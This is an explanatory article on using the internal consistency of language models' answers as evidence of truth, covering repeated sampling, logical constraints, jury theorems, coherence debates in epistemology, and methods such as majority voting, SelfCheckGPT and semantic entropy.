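# Internal consistency as a signal of truth in language models

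## What a consistency check on a language model is

A consistency check on a language model compares several of the model's answers with one another, whereas an ordinary test compares each answer with a known correct one. The check relies on the fact that true statements cannot contradict each other. If a model gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and then gives 1937, at least one of the answers is wrong, and a user can see this without knowing anything about the bridge.

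Researchers want such a signal because an ordinary test needs an answer key, and nobody has one for many of the questions people ask models. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) examines three such cases: chess positions that engines judge better than any human, forecasts of events that have not happened yet, and legal judgements on which people disagree. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win the cup without doing so. If the model gave a lower figure, researchers could have identified an error years before the tournament.

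Consistency checks have revealed errors in Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns and no castling does not change the game, so the rating should not change either. Across 200,000 such positions, the engine's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When two such ratings differ, at least one must be wrong, and a novice can see this even in positions that a grandmaster could not rate correctly.

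### Why one model gives different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then samples one, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Above zero, the same question can lead to different answers on different runs, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) explains.

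In practice, a model's output can vary even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at that setting, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The cause was traffic on the server, which processes many users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and the tiny differences that result can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The two birthplace answers are also compatible, since Queens is part of New York City, so different answers need not contradict each other.

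How much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated depends on how the model distributes probability among the possible answers. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2024) describes the pattern that makes repeated sampling appealing as a check. A model that learned a fact in training puts most of the probability on one answer, while a model that didn't spreads it more evenly, so its repeated answers disagree. But in the paper's tests of 26 models, which are now old, the larger ones were also more consistent when they were wrong.

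Current products still often vary in their answers. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to prompts that call for a list, and two responses to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. This is not an error rate, because many of the prompts have several good answers. The study also could not separate the model's own randomness from changes in the web search results. Recent models are much more consistent on narrower tasks. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly offered models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble, and found that OpenAI's models became more consistent with each generation from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with few exceptions. This result measures only consistency, since a preference about risk is neither true nor false.

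### Contradiction and what follows from it

A statement is a sentence that is either true or false, such as "A golden retriever is a dog". Its negation, "A golden retriever is not a dog", is true exactly when the statement is false. A set of statements entails another statement if that statement is true in every conceivable situation where the whole set is true. For example, "A golden retriever is a dog" and "Every dog is a mammal" together entail "A golden retriever is a mammal". Anyone who accepts the first two statements but denies the third contradicts themselves.

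A set of statements is consistent if all of them could be true together, though many papers on language models also use "consistency" more loosely, for giving the same answer twice. The Open Logic Project's *Chapter 3 Other logical notions* calls consistent statements "jointly possible". It gives the example of three statements about a wild animal park, which are that there are at least four giraffes there, that there are no more than two Martians there, and that every giraffe there is a Martian. Any two of these could be true together, but all three could not, so a check that only compares answers in pairs would miss the contradiction.

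At least one statement in an inconsistent set is false, but logic alone cannot determine which. For example, two more of the textbook's sentences, "Jane's only brother is shorter than her" and "Jane's only brother is taller than her", cannot both be true, but both are false if the siblings are the same height.

The statements in a consistent set can all be false, so consistency does not guarantee that any of them is true. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster assigns probability one to any event that includes that outcome and probability zero to any event that rules it out. These numbers are useless as forecasts, even though they obey every rule of probability and no set of bets could exploit a conflict among them.

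Philosophers know this difficulty from an old debate over whether truth consists in coherence, a stronger property than consistency, in which statements entail or help to explain one another. One objection, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, is that even a plainly false statement fits into some coherent set of statements. *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "Jane Austen was hanged for murder". It also reports Nicholas Rescher's more modest suggestion that coherence may be a good but fallible test of truth. Methods that look for truth in a model's consistency depend only on this modest claim, which must be tested experimentally for a given model and kind of question.

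### How much a rule can exclude

Counting the combinations of answers that a check rules out shows how strong it is. A model can label each of the three retriever statements, A, B and C, as true or false, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The rule "A and B together require C" is a logical constraint, meaning that it forbids some combinations of answers. It forbids exactly one of the eight, the one that labels A and B true but C false. All three statements are in fact true, so six of the seven remaining combinations include at least one wrong answer, and one of those six gets all three wrong.

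A claim and its negation constrain each other more tightly. Two yes-or-no answers allow four combinations, and requiring exactly one "yes" rules out two of them. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), which uses the retriever example, gives the three-statement rule an informativeness of 0.193 and the negation rule 1.0. Both figures match the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations without the rule divided by the number with it: log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.193 and log₂(4/2) = 1.

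Constraints add up. Ask a model about A, B, C and the negation of each, and the six answers allow 64 combinations. The three negation rules cut these to eight, and the entailment then cuts them to seven. So 57 of the 64 are gone, yet only one of the seven left is wholly true, and no further use of the same rules can pick it out. That takes something from outside, for example independent knowledge that A and B are true, or a reason to think that the model's mistakes would not line up so neatly. (The count shows what a rule could exclude. Models do not answer at random, so it does not show how often a rule will catch one.)

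A language model can remove the contradictions from its answers without correcting its errors, as a small legal experiment shows. In *Time as Structure* (2026), models answered six questions about whether a claim had met its deadline, including the filing date, the deadline, the number of days late and the verdict. Arithmetic and logic limit which answers can be true together. When GPT-5.4 received the questions separately, its answers contradicted one another in four of seven cases. When it received all six in one request, the contradictions disappeared, probably because a model that sees its earlier answers can fit the later ones to them. The number of verdicts matching the tribunal's went from five to four, but seven cases are far too few to show that accuracy fell.

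### What the checks compare

The simplest comparison is between repeated answers to the same question, often to return the most common one (majority voting, which the literature calls "self-consistency"). A researcher can also perturb the question by changing its wording, format or order of options without changing the right answer. Related questions are those whose true answers are logically connected, like the ones about the retriever. When a model states probabilities, the rules of probability connect the answers, so the chance of rain and the chance of no rain must add up to one. In self-interrogation, a model or a second copy of it asks follow-up questions about an answer and compares the replies. Other methods search the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, for a pattern that has the properties truth should have, such as taking opposite values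 for a claim and its negation.

These comparisons catch different mistakes. Repeating a question can only reveal errors that the model makes some of the time. Pinhanez and colleagues put each question of a four-option general knowledge test to Llama-3.3-70B ten times at temperature 1, and counted the model as sure when at least nine answers agreed. It was sure on 94% of the questions, and both sure and wrong on 16% of all the questions. More repetition would have done little to reveal those errors. Asking a related question is more likely to reveal them, because the model may get one question wrong and the related one right.

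A model can also answer single questions accurately but become inconsistent when they are reworded. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but stayed consistent across the reformulations of a question in only 60.3% of cases. Rewrites that changed the logical form, such as a double negation, caused more failures than a switch to the passive voice.

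### Scoring a method

Researchers test a consistency method on questions that have an answer key, which they hide from the method. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model, or a method that chooses among its answers, gets right.

Many methods attach a score to an answer instead of choosing one. The score might be the number of repeats out of ten that agreed, and the test is whether correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three correct answers have agreement scores of 10, 9 and 7, and two wrong answers have scores of 8 and 4, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the model instead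 repeated the second wrong answer all ten times, that answer's score would rise from 4 to 10. It would then tie with the best correct answer, which counts as half a success, and outscore the other two. This one repeated error would lower the AUROC to 2.5/6, or about 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

### Answers and beliefs

Consistent answers may not express something the model believes. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a mind or a model can represent something without believing it, and that belief in particular is judged by whether it is true. A model continuing a novel, for example, has to keep track of what a character thinks but need not share the character's opinion. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make coherence one of four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. The others are accuracy, uniformity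 across subjects, and use, meaning that the state plays a part in what the model does.

A model can give consistent answers about a choice it hasn't settled on. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of twenty questions, in which the model silently picks one of ten numbers and answers yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which number it had picked. GPT-4o's choice changed on about 43% of turns on average, and at least once in every game, yet a second model acting as judge found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers to the other player. The game is hard for a model that has nowhere to write down its choice, and the tested models are no longer current.

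More recent work finds greater consistency in stronger models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each answer as a noisy reading of one hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They asked models about 500 cases in each of three settings (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments), using 16 different prompts per case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then estimated the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. For the best of these models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weak models scored much lower and shifted their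 decisions when the same choice was presented as a bet.

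## When agreement between answers is evidence of truth

Agreement between two answers is evidence of truth only when right answers are more likely to be agreed with than wrong ones. Philosophers have worked out the conditions for this by imagining witnesses in court, and the same arithmetic applies to a language model's answers.

### Two answers as two witnesses

Suppose two witnesses answer the same question. Each is right with probability p, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is. The question has a single right answer, so the witnesses agree whenever both are right, which happens with probability p × p = p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and then they agree only if they make the same mistake. Let c be the chance that two wrong answers coincide. The witnesses then agree on a wrong answer with probability (1 − p)²c. Among all the cases in which they agree,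 the share in which they are right is

P(right given agreement) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²c)

Before anyone compares the answers, each has a chance p of being right. Agreement raises that chance if the fraction above is greater than p, which means that p must be greater than p² + (1 − p)²c. Subtracting p² from both sides leaves p(1 − p) > (1 − p)²c, and dividing by (1 − p)² gives the condition

c < p / (1 − p)

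Suppose two witnesses independently answer a question with one right answer and nine equally tempting wrong ones, and each is right 40% of the time. They both give the right answer with probability 0.16. They are both wrong with probability 0.36, and two wrong answers match 1/9 of the time, so they agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.36/9 = 0.04. An answer they agree on is therefore right with probability 0.16/0.20 = 0.80, compared with 0.40 for an answer from one witness. If a third such witness gives the same answer, the probability rises to 0.96.

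Suppose c is 0.8, which is roughly its value when nine in ten wrong answers are the same mistake. The witnesses agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288. The chance that an agreed answer is right is 0.16/0.448, or about 0.36, so agreement has made the answer slightly less credible. This fits the condition, since c is above p/(1 − p), which is about 0.67.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong witnesses always agree and c is 1. Agreement is then evidence of truth only if each witness is right more than half the time.

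### Independence and what breaks it

The formula multiplies the witnesses' chances together, which is valid only if their successes and failures are independent. Suppose the second witness copies the first witness's answer half of the time and otherwise answers alone, with p = 0.4 and nine equally likely wrong answers as before. They agree on the right answer with probability 0.28 and on a wrong one with probability 0.32, so agreement raises the chance of being right to only about 0.47, compared with 0.80 for independent witnesses. If the second witness always copies, the chance stays at 0.40.

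Witnesses can be independent even if their reports are related. In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) gives the example of a son who reports a leak in the bathroom. His report makes it more likely that the daughter will report a leak too, because there probably is one. The relevant kind of independence is conditional, meaning that once we know whether there is a leak, one child's report gives no further information about what the other will say. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, defends this as the right definition and adds that a little influence between witnesses weakens the effect of agreement but does not eliminate it.

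Witnesses who never communicate can still be right or wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes of this, such as the same misleading evidence, the same concepts and methods, or a hot room that distracts everyone. A mistake that recurs for such a reason is a shared error. Two samples from a language model share many such causes, since the same training produced both. Neither sample influences the other, and for any one question they are separate draws from the same probabilities. But a user does not know those probabilities. If one sample is wrong, the question is more likely to be one that the model tends to get wrong, so the other sample is more likely to be wrong too.

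### From two witnesses to many

The best-known result about larger groups is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, which concerns a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If the voters are independent and each is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, then a larger (odd) number of voters is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability of a right verdict approaches 1 as the group grows. It approaches 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a very large group is very likely to be close to p, which is more than half. With p = 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.65 for three voters, 0.75 for 11 and about 0.98 for 101.

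When each voter is more often wrong than right, the theorem implies that larger groups are less likely to be right. With p = 0.4, the same three groups are right with probability 0.35, 0.25 and 0.02, so a single voter is more reliable than any larger group. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, respond to the worry that people might be systematically incompetent by pointing out that a voter who knew about this weakness could correct it by reversing every answer. This remedy doesn't help with a voter who is usually right but goes wrong on certain questions, unless someone can identify those questions.

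With more than two options, the most common answer can win without a majority. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that in a very large group of independent voters, the most common answer is almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. The witnesses who are right 40% of the time meet this condition if their mistakes are spread evenly over nine answers, because each wrong answer then gets less than 7% of the votes. But if nine in ten of their mistakes are the same, that wrong answer gets 54%, and adding voters makes it more likely to win.

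Shared influence can also lead a group of competent voters to the wrong answer. Suppose that each voter would be right with probability p when judging alone, but instead copies an opinion leader with probability f. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by judging alone and correctly, which has probability (1 − f)p. The majority of a very large group will overrule the leader's mistake only if this probability is more than one half, so f must be less than 1 − 1/(2p). If voters are right 60% of the time when judging alone, they must copy the leader less than one time in six.

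Most real groups share evidence, even if they have no leader. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption often fails for this reason, arguably in every courtroom. Jurors all see the same body of evidence about the crime rather than the crime itself, so adding jurors adds interpretations of that evidence but no new evidence.

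A natural way to make the jurors' remaining differences independent is to consider one case at a time, with the evidence held fixed. But some cases then violate the other assumption, that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security video. Almost every juror will get this case wrong, and the majority of a thousand jurors is more likely to be wrong than a single juror.

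Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore proved a more modest theorem, which allows for misleading cases as long as helpful ones are at least as common at every level of difficulty. Larger groups are still more accurate under this theorem, but instead of approaching certainty, their accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the evidence points the right way, plus half the share in which it points neither way. Repeated sampling from a language model has a similar ceiling, because with enough samples the most common answer will be the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, whether or not it is correct.

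### Lewis, BonJour and the worthless witness

The philosophical debate concerns coherence as well as simple agreement. Suppose one doubtful witness places John at the scene of a robbery, another reports that he owns a gun, and a third reports that he paid a large sum into the bank the next day. The reports fit together, although no two of them entail the third. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis, in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), counted a set of statements as coherent when each statement is more probable if the others are assumed to be true.

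Lewis argued that unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly credible. There are a great many false stories a witness could tell, so "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". In the terms used above, c is very small. Lewis added that each report must be at least weak evidence on its own.

Laurence BonJour rejected that condition in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), arguing that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He held that if independent witnesses agree closely enough, truth-telling eventually becomes the only available explanation. He needed this claim to show that coherence could justify our beliefs about the world without any belief being credible on its own.

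Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, proved that BonJour's claim that agreement can support reports that carry no weight individually fails under the usual definitions. A report carries no weight if hearing it leaves the probability of the reported event unchanged, which means the witness is as likely to make the report when it is false as when it is true. If two such witnesses are conditionally independent, the probability that both make the report is the product of their individual probabilities. That product is also the same whether the report is true or false, so the two reports together leave the probability of the event unchanged. For example, suppose two people guess at random among ten answers. Each is right with probability p = 0.1, and if both are wrong, their guesses coincide with probability 1/9, which equals p/(1 − p). If they agree, the chance that they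 are right is still 0.1, because they were equally likely to agree on any of the ten answers.

Some philosophers accept the proof but dispute what it means. Poston describes noticing an odd shadow one night in his two-year-old son's bedroom. The next day the boy said something like "snake", and a few days later his sister said it too while they were playing. None of these events seemed to mean anything on its own, since the children often pretended to see animals, but together they prompted a search that turned up a real snake. Poston concludes that coherence can turn reports that seemed irrelevant into evidence. One can reply that the shadow and the children's remarks were always slight evidence, too slight for a parent to notice, and that this is all Lewis required. BonJour gradually moved away from his original position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist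 Theories of Epistemic Justification*.

### Can a more coherent set be less likely to be true?

In *What Price Coherence?* (1994), Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued against coherence as a guide to truth, on the grounds that a more coherent set of statements can be less likely to be true. In their example, a detective has strong evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then discovers that Dunnit has an identical twin, which explains the conflict and makes the detective's beliefs more coherent. But the enlarged set of beliefs is less likely to be entirely true, because the added belief could also be false. Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepts that Klein and Warfield prove this much.

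The usual reply is that the argument leaves out the evidence. A detective who forms a belief about a twin has some reason for it. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that the larger set of statements can be more probable once we take into account that a source has reported each one.

In a standard example, one source reports that an animal named Tweety is a bird, another that Tweety cannot fly, and a third that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals: 10 penguins, 10 ostriches, 480 flying birds and 500 flightless mammals. Before any reports, the chance that Tweety is a flightless bird is 2% and the chance that it is a penguin is 1%, so the larger set of claims is less probable, as Klein and Warfield argued. Now suppose the sources are independent and each is ten times as likely to make its report if it is true than if it is false. After the first two reports, the chance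 that both are true is about 17%. After the third, the chance that all three are true is about 48%.

This reply shows that greater coherence can go with greater probability, but not that it always does. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), each showed that no general rule of that kind holds, even under conditions that favour the defender of coherence, where the sources are independent and all partly reliable.

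Bovens and Hartmann found pairs of sets whose order depends on how reliable the sources are. The table gives an invented example of such a pair. Each row describes a set of three statements and shows in how many of 100 equally likely situations none, one, two or all three of them are false.

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set X | 10 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Set Y | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

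Suppose three independent sources each report one of the statements. If each source is twice as likely to report a statement when it is true as when it is false, the chance that all three are true is 31% for set X and 29% for set Y. If each is ten times as likely, the chances are 77% and 80%, so Y now ranks higher. Good sources nearly rule out the situations in which two or three statements are false, so the ranking depends mostly on those in which exactly one is false, and X has more of these. A measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the statements, alone and in combination, ranks X and Y the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

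Olsson's theorem covers the even simpler case of two witnesses who make the same report. If a measure's value in this case depends on how probable the reported event was beforehand, the measure will sometimes give one such report a higher value than another that is more likely to be true.

In defense of coherence, Meijs and Douven's *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* describes various ways to avoid the results. Other philosophers have argued that a fair comparison of two sets should hold more factors equal, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the risk is that this could eventually make coherence a guide to truth by definition. The encyclopedia also describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, for almost all the established measures of coherence.

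In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) compare measures of coherence by how well they pick out sets of true statements when the sources are independent and partly reliable. Their new measure does better than the alternatives, and they argue that coherence is probably the best available guide to truth when more direct evidence is lacking. This is compatible with the impossibility results, which rule out an exceptionless link between coherence and truth but not a useful tendency. A tendency is enough for a practical check on a language model, provided that someone has measured how reliable the model's answers are. As Olsson stresses, we cannot judge how probable a set of statements is from its degree of coherence alone.

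### What makes a comparison informative

The two-witness formula extends to any kind of consistency check. Let s be the chance that a second answer fits the first when the first is right, and t the chance that it fits when the first is wrong. Then

P(right given a fit) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)t)

A fit is evidence of truth if s is greater than t, and its strength depends on the ratio of s to t. When the second answer comes from an independent witness to the same question, s is p and t is (1 − p)c, which gives the original formula. With p = 0.4 and the popular mistake, s is 0.40 and t is 0.48, so a fit counts slightly against the answer. Suppose instead that answers to a related question fit a right first answer 70% of the time (s = 0.7) and a wrong one 30% of the time (t = 0.3). A fit then raises the chance that the first answer is right from 0.40 to about 0.61, and a conflict lowers it to about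 0.22.

Many methods for language models assume that wrong answers differ from one another, which keeps t low. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) state this assumption precisely and test it in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. In its most practical form, a correct answer resembles the model's other answers to the same question more than an incorrect one does. They found that this held widely across eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries. But a comparison of averages can give this result even if the model repeats the same mistake on a minority of questions, and agreement is misleading on those questions.

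A second answer is a useful check on the first to the extent that the two would be wrong for different reasons. Suppose a model incorrectly answers that a bridge opened in 1937. If asked again, it will probably repeat 1937. If asked how old the bridge was in 1950, it may well subtract 1937 from 1950 and answer 13, which is consistent with the mistake. It would be better to ask who was mayor at the opening and when that person held office, because the model may have learned those facts from other texts.

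The same consideration determines whether to trust a direct answer or one inferred from other answers. A group deciding whether a conclusion is true can vote on the conclusion itself, or vote on the premises and accept whatever follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the better procedure depends, roughly, on whether the members judge the conclusion or the premises more reliably. If all the members share a misconception about the conclusion, more votes on it will not correct the error, but votes on the premises can, as long as the misconception does not extend to the premises too.

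## Asking the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer

Majority voting assumes that a model's wrong answers differ from one another. Related methods that use repeated samples to score an answer, instead of choosing one, make the same assumption. Several recent experiments have tested it.

### How the vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method at Google. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. They then sampled many such texts at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varied, and took the final answer from each. If the m samples end in the answers a₁, a₂, …, aₘ, the method returns

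argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

The term 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if sampled answer i is a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. The argmax is the answer with the most votes.

One of the paper's examples asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM-540B took the most probable token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of its samples reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues expected this pattern to be common, because many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, whereas different mistakes usually lead to different wrong answers. In the formula for two witnesses, this means that c, the chance that two wrong answers coincide, is small.

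With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain. Extra votes soon add little if the samples tend to be wrong together. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if the correlation between votes is γ, the share of correct votes varies as much with n votes as it would with n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 40 votes are equivalent to about 8 independent votes, and 1,000 are equivalent to about 10.

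Voting still helps newer models, though strong ones have less to gain. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) sampled ten answers per question on six sets of short-answer questions. Voting raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 64.3% to 72.2%, and that of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B from 81.4% to 82.7%.

Counting votes is easy when the answer is a number or a letter, but two good summaries of an article almost never match word for word. Oh and Lee therefore trained a method that turns each response into a list of numbers and selects the response most similar to the others. On open-ended questions about common misconceptions, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of truthful answers from 39.9% to 43.5%.

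### Scoring an answer by how much its repeats vary

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used repeated samples to find invented facts in longer texts. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, mostly people, and then sampled 20 more passages on each. For every sentence in the original passage, they asked ChatGPT whether each of the 20 samples supported it. A "yes" counted as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average of these values over the N samples:

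S = (1/N) Σₙ xₙ

A sentence scores 0.75 if 15 of the 20 samples fail to support it. Such a sentence is probably false, on the theory that a model repeats facts it has learned, while the details it invents vary from sample to sample.

Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Manakul and colleagues measured how well the score found these sentences using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the sentences with the worst scores are false. Random scores would get 73.0 out of 100, and SelfCheckGPT got 93.4. Checking the sentences against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article did only slightly better (93.6), although it was clearly better at picking out true sentences (73.1 against 67.1). However, GPT-3's errors were easy to detect because it invented some of the passages entirely.

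Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, developed it because a model can word the same answer in many ways. They sample several answers and use a smaller language model to test whether each answer entails the other, given the question. If the entailment holds in both directions, the two answers go into the same group. The probability of a group, p(g), is the total probability of the answers in it, and the semantic entropy is

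SE = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" half of the time, "Rome" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. These are three meanings, so the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94. If the model says "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", two of the answers merge into a group with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33. If every answer means the same thing, the entropy is zero. For models that do not reveal their probabilities, researchers can use the share of samples in each group instead.

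Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. It averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The grouping sometimes fails. For example, when they asked in what year or on what day a British broadcaster launched its digital service, "1998" and "1 October 1998" ended up in different groups because the year does not entail the day.

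Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that depend on randomness in sampling. For example, one model sometimes named the correct target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. The researchers warn that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, perhaps because it learned a misconception in training. Entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers have the same meaning, whether or not they are correct.

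### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They recorded a model's answer at temperature zero and then took 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, they called the error self-consistent.

For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, semantic entropy separated correct answers from scattered errors with an AUROC of 0.88. When the errors were self-consistent, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for scattered errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

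The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, because a correct answer can be little more consistent than an error that every sample repeats. How common these errors are matters more in practice. Tan and colleagues counted them in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On the science questions, larger models made far fewer scattered errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which repeated sampling cannot reveal, therefore made up a larger share of the errors that remained.

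Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether its own answers to the science questions were true, the AUROC was 0.76 for scattered errors and 0.63 for self-consistent ones. They did not establish what causes self-consistent errors, but suggested misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

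Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which could affect how similar their mistakes are. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one makes this hard to test, because the two usually differ in their training as well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open models whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off without changing the parameters.

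Althoubi tested eight set-ups on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The set-ups were two sizes of Qwen3, each in both modes, and four other models. Each set-up produced eight samples per problem, for a total of 74,944.

Althoubi's collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random from the samples, are the same. It is a direct estimate of c in the two-witness formula. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

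C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The denominator is the number of ways to pick one wrong sample and then another, and the numerator is the number of those ways in which the two answers match. Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, of which four give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. Then C = (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. C would be 1 if all six gave the same answer and 0 if all six gave different answers.

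The table shows the average index for Qwen3 over the problems with at least two wrong samples.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
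| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this would be about 0.001. They are not fully independent, however, because they involve only two models. Four of the differences are small enough that each could be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that all ten are in the same direction.

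Reasoning also makes the models more accurate, so the problems they still get wrong may be of a different kind. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems.

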